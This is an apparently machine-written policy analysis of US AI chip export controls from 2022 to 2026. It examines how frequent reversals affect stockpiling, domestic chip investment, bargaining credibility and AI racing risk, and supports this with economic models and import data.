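# Reversals in AI chip export controls and their credibility as a safety tool

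## Chip export controls and why they matter for AI safety

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending advanced processors to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States introduced the most important controls on 7 October 2022, mainly to keep China from acquiring the chips that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the US controls. Since 2022 BIS has tightened the rules repeatedly and relaxed some of them. It dropped a worldwide licensing scheme two days before companies had to comply in full.

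These rules also interest people who worry mainly that advanced AI could cause serious accidents, be misused, or prove impossible for humans to control. Computing power, or "compute", is one of the few inputs to AI that a government can count and withhold, so some researchers hope to base international safety agreements on it. The success of such agreements would depend partly on whether other countries believe the rules will last.

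Frequent changes to export controls may have effects separate from those of the controls themselves. A Chinese company might buy a domestic chip because the controls prevent it from getting an American one. It might also buy the domestic chip while the American one is on sale, because sales could stop next year. Both purchases look the same in sales figures, but a steady policy would lead only to the first.

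### AI chips and the few firms that make them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images. GPUs carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits them to AI because training or running a model consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the dominant supplier, adapted its products to this work. In 2016 Nvidia began fitting its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor through a very wide connection. In 2017 it added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one clock cycle.

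Few companies can do any one stage of AI chip production at the highest level. In design, AMD's best chip of 2025 slightly outperformed Nvidia's on 16-bit arithmetic, yet Nvidia has kept its market, in large part because other software depends on its CUDA programming tools. Nvidia relies on Taiwan's TSMC to fabricate its chips, including the 2022 H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The most advanced plants need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Nvidia's processors have grown close to the largest area such a machine can expose in one step, so since 2024 the company has joined two pieces of silicon into one processor. American and Korean producers lead in advanced memory, though Chinese firms already make an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

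Hardly any of this manufacturing takes place in the United States. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* points out that most of it is in Asia, where Taiwanese, South Korean and, more recently, Japanese plants make the logic chips, and South Korean, Japanese and Chinese plants make the memory. But American companies have long dominated the supply of much of the equipment these plants use, and US law builds on the plants' dependence on it. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US control if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if major equipment in the plant that made it is such a product.

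A June 2026 case shows how far this extends. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and automotive software in plants that relied on such equipment. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would use them, so the goods needed American licences. BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million. A separate version of the rule covers advanced computing chips anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that version when rewriting other parts of its chip policy in November 2026.

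### What the rules count, and how BIS changes them

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a score, total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting each step as two operations, so datasheet figures normally include it already. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that handles several bit lengths gets the highest of their scores.

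For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparse data, meaning grids in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS counts only dense data, and as University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page notes, the figure then halves, to 1,979 trillion. The datasheet number already contains the factor of 2, so the calculation is short:

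1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its score is the same. The H100 scores more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 TPP. Chips that score as little as 1,600 TPP also need a licence if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. In November 2026 BIS also set a threshold of 12 million TPP, roughly 760 H100s, for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

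TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the thresholds, but according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, it has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second. The far more tightly controlled H100 has 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users, and according to Triolo, US officials realised only later how well the H20 suited that use. In January 2026, BIS adopted a policy that caps memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

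Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats applications. It normally refuses them under a presumption of denial, but judges each on its merits under case-by-case review. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies both policies to China. Chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP), such as Nvidia's H200, get case-by-case review when exported from the United States to China if the exporter meets a list of conditions. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval.

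BIS can make such changes very quickly. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting a final one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from that sequence, and BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which binds companies before the comment period ends. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Sometimes BIS acts without publishing a rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia, AMD and Intel by letter that chips they had been free to sell to China now needed licences.

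The exemption from public notice makes sense for a security agency, since months of notice would give buyers time to stock up. But it also applies when BIS loosens controls, and the January 2026 policy took effect the day it was published. The procedure doesn't require BIS to keep a rule for any length of time.

### From national security to AI safety

The stated purpose of the controls is national security. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* links them to concern about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of applying commercial advances in chips and AI to military ends. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rules to rented computing power, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the change as closing a route around existing restrictions on sensitive technology. BIS also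 gave security reasons for loosening the controls in its January 2026 policy, which cites the benefits of American leadership in AI. Miller & Chevalier also see BIS increasingly using the controls as a tool of foreign policy. Others make three main arguments for the controls as a safety tool.

One safety argument for chip export controls is that they could give American developers more time. If these developers are well ahead of their nearest rivals, they can hold back a model for further testing, or fix a fault in its training, without losing first place. Controls that slow the rivals would lengthen the period in which they can do this. American officials make a somewhat different argument. Triolo reports that they fear the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has defended controls on the ground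 that democratic AI must prevail over autocratic AI. Those are reasons to be first, but they do not commit anyone to slowing down once ahead, and a company could use its lead to go faster instead. A lead based on hardware may also not last long. Del Sozzo and colleagues find little evidence, current or historical, that performance gaps created by export controls persist.

Another argument for controlling chips is that compute is much easier to see and withhold than algorithms or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sums up the reasoning in three properties of compute: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can deny access to chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. A state that knows where the advanced chips are therefore has some idea of who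 could be training a very powerful model.

Export controls provide less information about who uses chips, and how, than the safety argument for them needs. They assume that someone can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and notice if it moves to a forbidden user, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability. Allowing some sales under licence may reveal more than a ban, because an exporter applying under the January 2026 policy must list remote users with ties to China and several other countries. BIS does not get this information from a company that never applies.

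The remaining argument is that a government that controls the supply of chips can use it to bargain. It can offer access to countries that accept inspections or limits on AI development, and cut off those that break their word. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who sees the 2022 and 2023 controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced chips. The comparison is with nuclear technology, where civilian help has come with inspections. This leverage lasts only while a few firms and countries dominate production, which Ansari expects to be temporary.

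The argument for maintaining a lead requires controls that stay tight, while the bargaining argument requires controls that a government can relax, because a permanent ban gives the other side nothing to gain by cooperating. Bargaining also depends on credibility, since the other side has to expect that the offer will stand if it complies and that the threat is real if it does not. Loosening controls is therefore not a safety failure if it secures a commitment in return. It is damaging when it happens for unrelated reasons, or when the next administration, or the same one a few months later, may undo it.

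### The record from October 2022 to November 2026

Becher and Miller & Chevalier record most of the changes below. Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) describes the December 2024 package, and the law firm Pillsbury describes the December 2025 announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) covers what happened to the "Affiliates Rule", which would apply existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The blacklist is chiefly the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that need special licences.

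| Date | Change | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Tighter | Becher |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Wider limits catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter | Becher |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Controls on HBM; 140 companies join the Entity List | Tighter | Allen and Goldston |
| 15 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing in three tiers | Tighter | Miller & Chevalier |
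| 16 Jan 2025 | New checks for chip factories and packaging firms | Tighter | Miller & Chevalier |
| Apr 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and similar chips need licences for China | Tighter | Triolo |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS says it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Miller & Chevalier |
| Jul 2025 | Washington tells Nvidia it may resume H20 sales | Looser | Becher |
| Aug 2025 | Licences in return for 15% of the revenue from China | Looser | Becher |
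| 30 Sep 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Miller & Chevalier |
| 10 Nov 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 8 Dec 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% fee | Looser | Pillsbury |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule extended to 10 Jan 2027 | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
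| 19 Nov 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese firms and for exports to five more countries | Tighter | Morrison Foerster |

Many observers see no steady policy. Becher describes Washington as "toggling" bans, tariffs and licences. Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, complains of changing requirements and a "climate of uncertainty" throughout the supply chain. The AI Diffusion Rule is perhaps the best example. BIS disowned it in May 2025 but did not formally remove it until November 2026, and for eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

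Morrison Foerster, by contrast, sees BIS as having progressively expanded the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". This view has good support, since every change in the table up to April 2025 made the rules stricter, and the 2023 changes responded to a predictable move, Nvidia's redesign of its chips to fit under the old limits. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the later loosening in a January 2026 BIS statement, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

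Much of the disagreement goes away once the reach of the rules (what they cover) is separated from their ceiling (the best chip that China may legally buy). The reach has grown fairly steadily, from chips and tools to memory, then to factories' customers and rented computing power. The Affiliates Rule is the main exception. The ceiling has moved up and down. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the total processing performance (TPP) of the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with that of the best one Nvidia could export. Under the rules of early 2025, the best chip available in the United States was 23.6 times as powerful. Once the H200 became exportable, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as the original 2022 rules would have allowed. The H200 still needs a licence, with conditions that the 2022 rules did not attach to the chips they left uncontrolled. But by this measure, three years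 of rule-making had produced no lasting increase in strictness.

Between April and August 2025, the H20 went from freely exportable to blocked, then to permitted, then to permitted for a share of the revenue. Lawyers looking back from late 2026 can see four years of gradual tightening, but that trend was of little use to a Chinese buyer placing orders in mid-2025. Even a buyer who had correctly predicted it would have been wrong about that summer.

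## How expected rule changes alter behaviour

Like chip buyers, investors deciding whether to build a chip factory had to guess what the rules would be, but over a much longer period. So did AI developers trying to estimate how long their rivals would be short of computing power. People in this position act on the rule they expect, so a rule can change behaviour before it takes effect, and even if it never does.

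### Threats and promises

A government that uses chips to bargain needs both a threat to deny them and a promise to supply them. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* define a threat as a pledge to impose costs and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits, each depending on what the other side does. If the threat fails, the government has to carry it out, and American chipmakers lose the sales. If the promise works, the supplier has to keep supplying chips after the other side has done its part, with little further to gain. The commitment problem arises when the supplier would benefit from breaking the promise at that point, because the other side can foresee this and has little reason to believe the promise.

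One remedy is to give up some freedom of choice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer cannot credibly claim that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic is risky because there is no sale if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions.

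Schelling observed that foreign partners expect the president's negotiators to give way if they are free to accept any deal, but that the negotiators' position holds if a law fixes it and Congress will not meet in time to change it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has almost no such constraint, since it can change a chip rule in a day. That freedom helps BIS as a regulator, but on Schelling's reasoning it weakens the United States as a negotiator.

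Ten years later Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, described a case that resembles a chip ban. In June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the message worked. Truman's demand was specific, and the French had reason to think that supplies would resume once they met it. Schelling generalizes this in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, where he says that the target has to understand what it must do to avoid the harm. A Chinese company that expects to lose its chips whatever it does has no reason to change its conduct.

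Suddenly tightening export rules makes a threat to deny chips more believable but a promise to supply them less believable. Loosening the rules without getting anything in return weakens the threat. It also does little to strengthen the promise, because supplying chips regardless of the buyer's conduct does not show that good conduct will keep them coming.

A government can run into the commitment problem even with good intentions and good information. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once there are houses, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. In the two-period version, people's choice in the first period, x₁, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. In the second period, the policymaker takes x₁ as given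 and picks the best π₂. This ignores ∂x₁/∂π₂, the effect that expecting π₂ had on x₁. The outcome is generally worse than under a rule fixed at the start, unless that effect is zero or x₁ makes no difference to welfare.

The same reasoning applies to chips, whichever policy Washington announces. If it promised a steady supply so that Chinese firms would not bother to develop their own chips, the more those firms came to depend on American chips, the more a cut-off would hurt them and the more it would tempt Washington. If it announced a permanent ban, a later government would have a reason to lift it once China had good chips of its own, because the ban would then deny China little while keeping Nvidia out of a market. Chinese firms can foresee both reversals. Elections make either promise harder to believe because, as Kydland and Prescott point out, a change of administration affects expectations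 immediately.

Promises between states can fail even when each side fully understands the other's motives. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) attributes this to shifts in power. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A similar problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Advanced chips raise this problem too, since they add to the buyer's strength and the seller cannot easily take them back. But Fearon notes that this problem leads to war over territory only if the territory changes hands in large pieces. A government can license chips in small batches, each depending on the buyer's conduct so far, which limits what either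 side loses if the other breaks the deal.

### When it pays to stockpile

The decision to stockpile depends on how the cost of buying a chip early compares with the expected cost of waiting. Suppose a chip costs 1 today. Buying it before it is needed costs an extra h, which covers storage, the money tied up and the value the chip loses as newer models appear. With probability p, a ban takes effect before the buyer needs the chip. The buyer then has to use a substitute, perhaps several weaker chips or a smuggled one, which costs s for the same work.

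Buying ahead costs 1 + h. Waiting costs 1 if there is no ban and s if there is one, which averages 1 + p(s − 1). Buying ahead therefore pays when

h < p(s − 1)

Here are the results for s = 2 and h = 0.3:

| Probability of a ban (p) | Cost of buying ahead | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Buy |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Buy |

A ban that everyone knows is coming, shown in the bottom row, gives buyers the strongest reason to stockpile, even though the policy is stable. If buyers' holding costs, h, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fifth of buyers stockpile when p is 0.2, half when it is 0.5, and all of them when the ban is certain.

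Warning time and instability are separate causes of stockpiling. Warning time lets buyers stock up before a ban that the government has already decided on takes effect. Instability keeps the probability of a ban above zero even when none is pending, so some buyers always hold extra stock. A government can prevent a last-minute rush by announcing a ban on the day it takes effect. But if it does this often, buyers learn that a ban could come any day, and they have more reason to stock up in quiet periods.

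The possibility of looser rules discourages stockpiling. If Washington may soon allow a better chip, chips already in the warehouse could lose value quickly, which raises h. At h = 0.6, the buyer facing an even chance of a ban would no longer stockpile. Rules that might move either way can therefore cause less stockpiling than rules that only tighten. The formula assumes that buyers care only about average cost. A company whose business would stop without chips faces a much higher s, and at s = 4, with h back at 0.3, it should buy ahead as soon as the chance of a ban exceeds one in ten.

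Importers behaved similarly when trade with China was under threat. Before China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, the United States decided each year whether to renew normal tariff rates on Chinese goods. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that trade rose ahead of the decision and fell after renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, even though traders put the average risk of non-renewal at only about 3.2% a year.

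The inequality helps to explain why such a small risk mattered. According to *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017), losing the normal rates in 2000 would have raised the average tariff from 4% to 31%, making the goods about 26% more expensive. Multiplying that 26% by the 3.2% risk gives roughly 0.8%, so buying early was worthwhile if it cost less than about 0.8% of the price. Holding durable goods for a few weeks may cost no more than that. AI chips lose value faster than most goods, but replacing a banned chip may also cost far more than an extra 26%. Chinese companies stockpiled chips in several waves between 2022 and 2024.

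### Why a home industry might grow or stall

A stockpile eventually runs out, and a lasting alternative requires factories. Most of the money spent on a chip factory is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover if the plant proves unprofitable. When costs are sunk and the future may soon become clearer, investors can benefit from waiting. This idea is most closely associated with the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

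A hypothetical factory costs 100 to build. It will earn 180 over its life if a ban on imported chips lasts, and 40 if the imports return. If both outcomes are equally likely, it will earn 110 on average, so building now brings an expected profit of 10. But if the owner can find out in a year whether the ban will last, they could wait and build only if it does. That gives them an even chance of making 80, for an expected profit of 40 before the cost of delay. Waiting is better unless the year's delay costs more than 30. If everyone expected the ban to last, the owner would build at once.

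Handley and Limão tested this reasoning on China's entry to the WTO. Chinese goods had faced normal American tariffs since 1980, but after the Tiananmen Square protests Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to revoke that treatment, and the House voted to do so three times. WTO membership ended that threat but left the tariffs largely unchanged, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of uncertainty.

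The study compared thousands of products, some of which had faced the threat of a much larger tariff increase than others. Between 2000 and 2005, Chinese exports to the United States grew faster in the industries that had been under the greater threat, but only where starting to export involved sunk costs. Handley and Limão identified these costs from how persistently exporters stayed in the market. They also allowed for changes in American demand and Chinese supply unrelated to the threat. They estimate that removing the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by about 38%, roughly a third of the growth in those years.

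Handley and Limão also found that uncertainty held trade back, apart from the effect of the tariffs exporters expected. Much of the gain came from narrowing the range of possible tariffs around the same average, and the rest came from fixing them below that average.

Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021) dispute the timing. In *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, they estimate that businesses at first thought the 1980 opening was quite likely to be reversed, but that this fear fell sharply in the mid-1980s and changed little when China joined the WTO. If so, WTO entry removed much less uncertainty than Handley and Limão suppose. The low yearly risk of losing normal tariffs, 3.2%, seems to support this view, but it amounts to a 28% chance of losing them at least once over ten years, which is serious for anyone making a ten-year investment.

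American export controls protect Chinese chipmakers much as a tariff would, because they keep out Nvidia's best products. In Handley and Limão's model, the fear of losing protection deters domestic firms just as the fear of new protection deters exporters. Their main evidence concerns exporters, however, so applying the model to Chinese chip factories relies largely on theory.

Chip buyers have a reason to want those factories even if investors hesitate, because a domestic supplier is insurance against the cost of a ban. If it lowers the cost of a substitute from 4 to 2, then with a 20% chance of a ban it is worth 0.4 per chip to the buyer, even in years when American chips stay on sale. A buyer might therefore accept somewhat worse domestic chips. But each buyer would prefer that the others keep the supplier in business, since it will be there for everyone if a ban comes.

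In theory, then, unstable export controls could either encourage or discourage the growth of a domestic chip industry. Insecure supply makes the industry more valuable to the country, but the possible return of imports makes it riskier for private investors. A government can offset that risk with subsidies, guaranteed orders or its own limits on imports. If a domestic industry grows quickly while foreign policy is unstable, this support may explain part of the growth. China's chip output has grown, though the causes are hard to separate.

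Lifting the ban does not close a factory that has already been built. Suppose that each chip costs 0.7 to make and that the owner needs another 0.5 per chip to recover the cost of construction. If returning imports push the price down to 1, nobody will build a new plant, but the existing one will keep running because it still earns 0.3 more than it spends on each chip. Its engineers have also gained experience, and its customers have written software for its products. A ban of a few years can therefore leave behind an industry that would never have developed with steady access to imports. The effect may fade, though, because each new generation of chips needs another large investment, which renewed imports could deter.

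### Racing and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how a lead affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

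Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to set its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to cut corners if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to the maximum of 1, and still win. If enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 80% at a gap of 0.2, 40% at 0.6, and zero at 1 or more.

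Enmity affects the leader's safety level as much as the gap does, so export controls that make the rival more hostile can cancel out the benefit of widening the gap. For example, if controls widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 but raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level stays at two-thirds.

Later models also suggest that a lead does not always help. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one developer gets a large enough discount, its rivals can hardly compete and the risk of disaster approaches zero, but a small discount can make everyone less safe. Export controls raise one side's costs instead of lowering the other's, so this result may not apply to them exactly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that racing is most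 likely when two states are almost level. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the risk of disaster. In their model, two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2 face no risk if neither knows any capability, even its own. The risk rises to one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and to five in twelve if each knows both. Without this information, a team can weigh only the average benefit of cutting corners, but learning that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives it a specific reason to take risks.

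This would be a problem for safety agreements, since inspections reveal what each side can do. But more recent work mostly favours openness. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by Emery-Xu and others that publishing capabilities reduces risk, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause as they watch each other. If progress stays hidden for a time, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's progress. A lasting agreement between governments looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model.

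Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a gap that a government can change by rewriting a rule, but their formula can be applied to one. Suppose enmity is 1, tight controls produce a gap of 1.4, and loose controls produce a gap of 0.2. If each is in force half the time, the risk of disaster alternates between zero and 80%, an average of 40%. A steady rule with the same average gap, 0.8, would give a risk of only 20%. Alternating is riskier because a lead beyond 1 does not reduce the risk any further, and the leader cannot save the excess for later. If both gaps were below 1, alternating would give the same average risk as a steady rule.

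Expected changes to export controls can lead both sides to race. A leader that expects the controls to lapse may hurry to use its advantage before they do. If a developer in the restricted country expects tighter controls, it has a reason to train its largest models before those controls take effect.

### Predictions

If the controls alone cause stockpiling, purchases should cluster between when a rule is announced and when it takes effect. If buyers also fear reversals, they should hold extra stock even when no rule is pending. They should also buy heavily just after Washington loosens the rules, in case it tightens them again, unless they expect better chips to become legal soon.

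The best test of why Chinese buyers choose domestic chips comes when American chips go back on sale. Those who switched only because of the ban should return to Nvidia, while those who want insurance against another ban should keep ordering some Chinese chips. An order from Beijing to buy Chinese could also keep orders at home, so it matters whether the buyers or the government made the decision. Private investors without state support are likely to hold back from new investment while the policy is in doubt, but existing factories are likely to keep running.

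In negotiations, a country that distrusts an American promise of chips will probably offer little for it, or insist on receiving the chips before doing its own part. Racing is harder to observe, because developers rarely reveal which tests they have skipped. If a lead makes developers more careful, the leading companies should test their models longer when controls widen their lead and less when it narrows.

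## Buying ahead of the rules, 2022 to 2024

Chinese buyers had little time to stock up before the first American chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October 2022, and its limits on AI chips took effect two weeks later. Some suppliers needed licences even before that. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), the rule codified letters that BIS had recently sent to certain American makers of chips and chipmaking tools.

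The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the short notice a year later, after a company asked for longer delays before future rules took effect. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. Buyers had more warning of most later controls, and some bought very heavily.

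### The A800 and H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it exceeded two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP). The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). That speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that continually exchange results. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, and BIS normally refused licences to sell them to China.

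Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures to comply. In November 2022 it released the A800, an A100 with slower connections to other chips, and it later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Both kept the computing power that counted towards the 4,800 limit.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. BIS also began to measure performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. Export Compliance Daily reports that the controls now covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS said that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

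Chinese companies placed large orders between the two rules. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, four of China's biggest internet companies, had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to The Sun (Malaysia), $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800s due in 2023 and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. Data Center Dynamics (2023) attributes the orders to fear that the Biden administration would ban the A800 as well. Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* reports Nvidia's more ordinary explanation, that such companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead.

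The AI boom makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips by mid-2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023), roughly as much as the whole Chinese market had ordered in 2022. Those orders could reflect panic buying, but Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that its worldwide data-centre revenue grew 217% that financial year, so a Chinese company could have tripled its orders and only kept pace with other buyers.

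Ordering early helped a buyer only if the chips arrived before the restrictions took effect, and most of these orders were due too late. The October 2023 rule gave companies until 17 November to comply. Lim (2023) reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. But on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the U.S. government had told it the restrictions applied to its chips immediately. More than $5 billion of orders for 2024 were then at risk. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, once as much as a quarter, fell to a mid-single-digit percentage. Nvidia blamed the licence requirements.

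Some buyers had still built up useful reserves. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2023 that the company had been the first to order H800s. He said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations" (Li, 2023). Baidu's chief executive said its reserves could keep improving its ERNIE Bot for up to two years, though he expected the shortage of the best chips to slow Chinese AI eventually (TechNode, 2023). Both men were reassuring investors, and neither said how many chips his company had.

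Companies that had stockpiled chips still had trouble planning for the longer term. The same month, Alibaba abandoned a plan to make its cloud division a separate company, reportedly because of uncertainty over the American controls (Fortune, 2023). Alibaba may have had other reasons too, but the decision resembles the delayed investment that theory predicts when rules are uncertain.

### Chipmaking equipment

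Chinese chip factories had much longer to prepare for limits on foreign equipment. The United States restricted exports of its own advanced tools in October 2022, but the factories also depended on Dutch and Japanese suppliers. According to the South China Morning Post, both governments agreed in January 2023 to an American request to add controls. Japan's took effect in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring licences for some machines in September, and its main restrictions on deliveries began in January 2024.

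The most important Dutch products are lithography machines, and even the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) type can make fairly advanced chips. Shen (2023) and TrendForce (2023) report Chinese customs data on these machines. *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* (Tom's Hardware) and JW Insights cover all kinds of equipment, and *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* (Tom's Hardware) covers the first months under the Dutch restrictions.

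| Period | Chinese imports | Amount | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jul 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | $2.58 billion | Up 65% | Shen |
| Jun–Jul 2023 | All chipmaking equipment | $5 billion | Up 70% | Tom's Hardware |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | All chipmaking equipment | $8.7 billion | Up 93% | JW Insights |
| Nov 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | $763 million | Tenfold | TrendForce |
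| Jan–Feb 2024 | Dutch lithography machines | 32 machines | Up 256% | Tom's Hardware |

In January 2023 ASML, which makes nearly all the Dutch machines, expected to sell China about $2.36 billion worth that year. China had imported more than that by the end of July. Counterpoint Research found that China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 15% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and reached 39% in the last quarter. The average price China paid for a Dutch machine also rose, from about $32 million in October to $48 million in November, which suggests that factories were buying the more advanced models while they still could.

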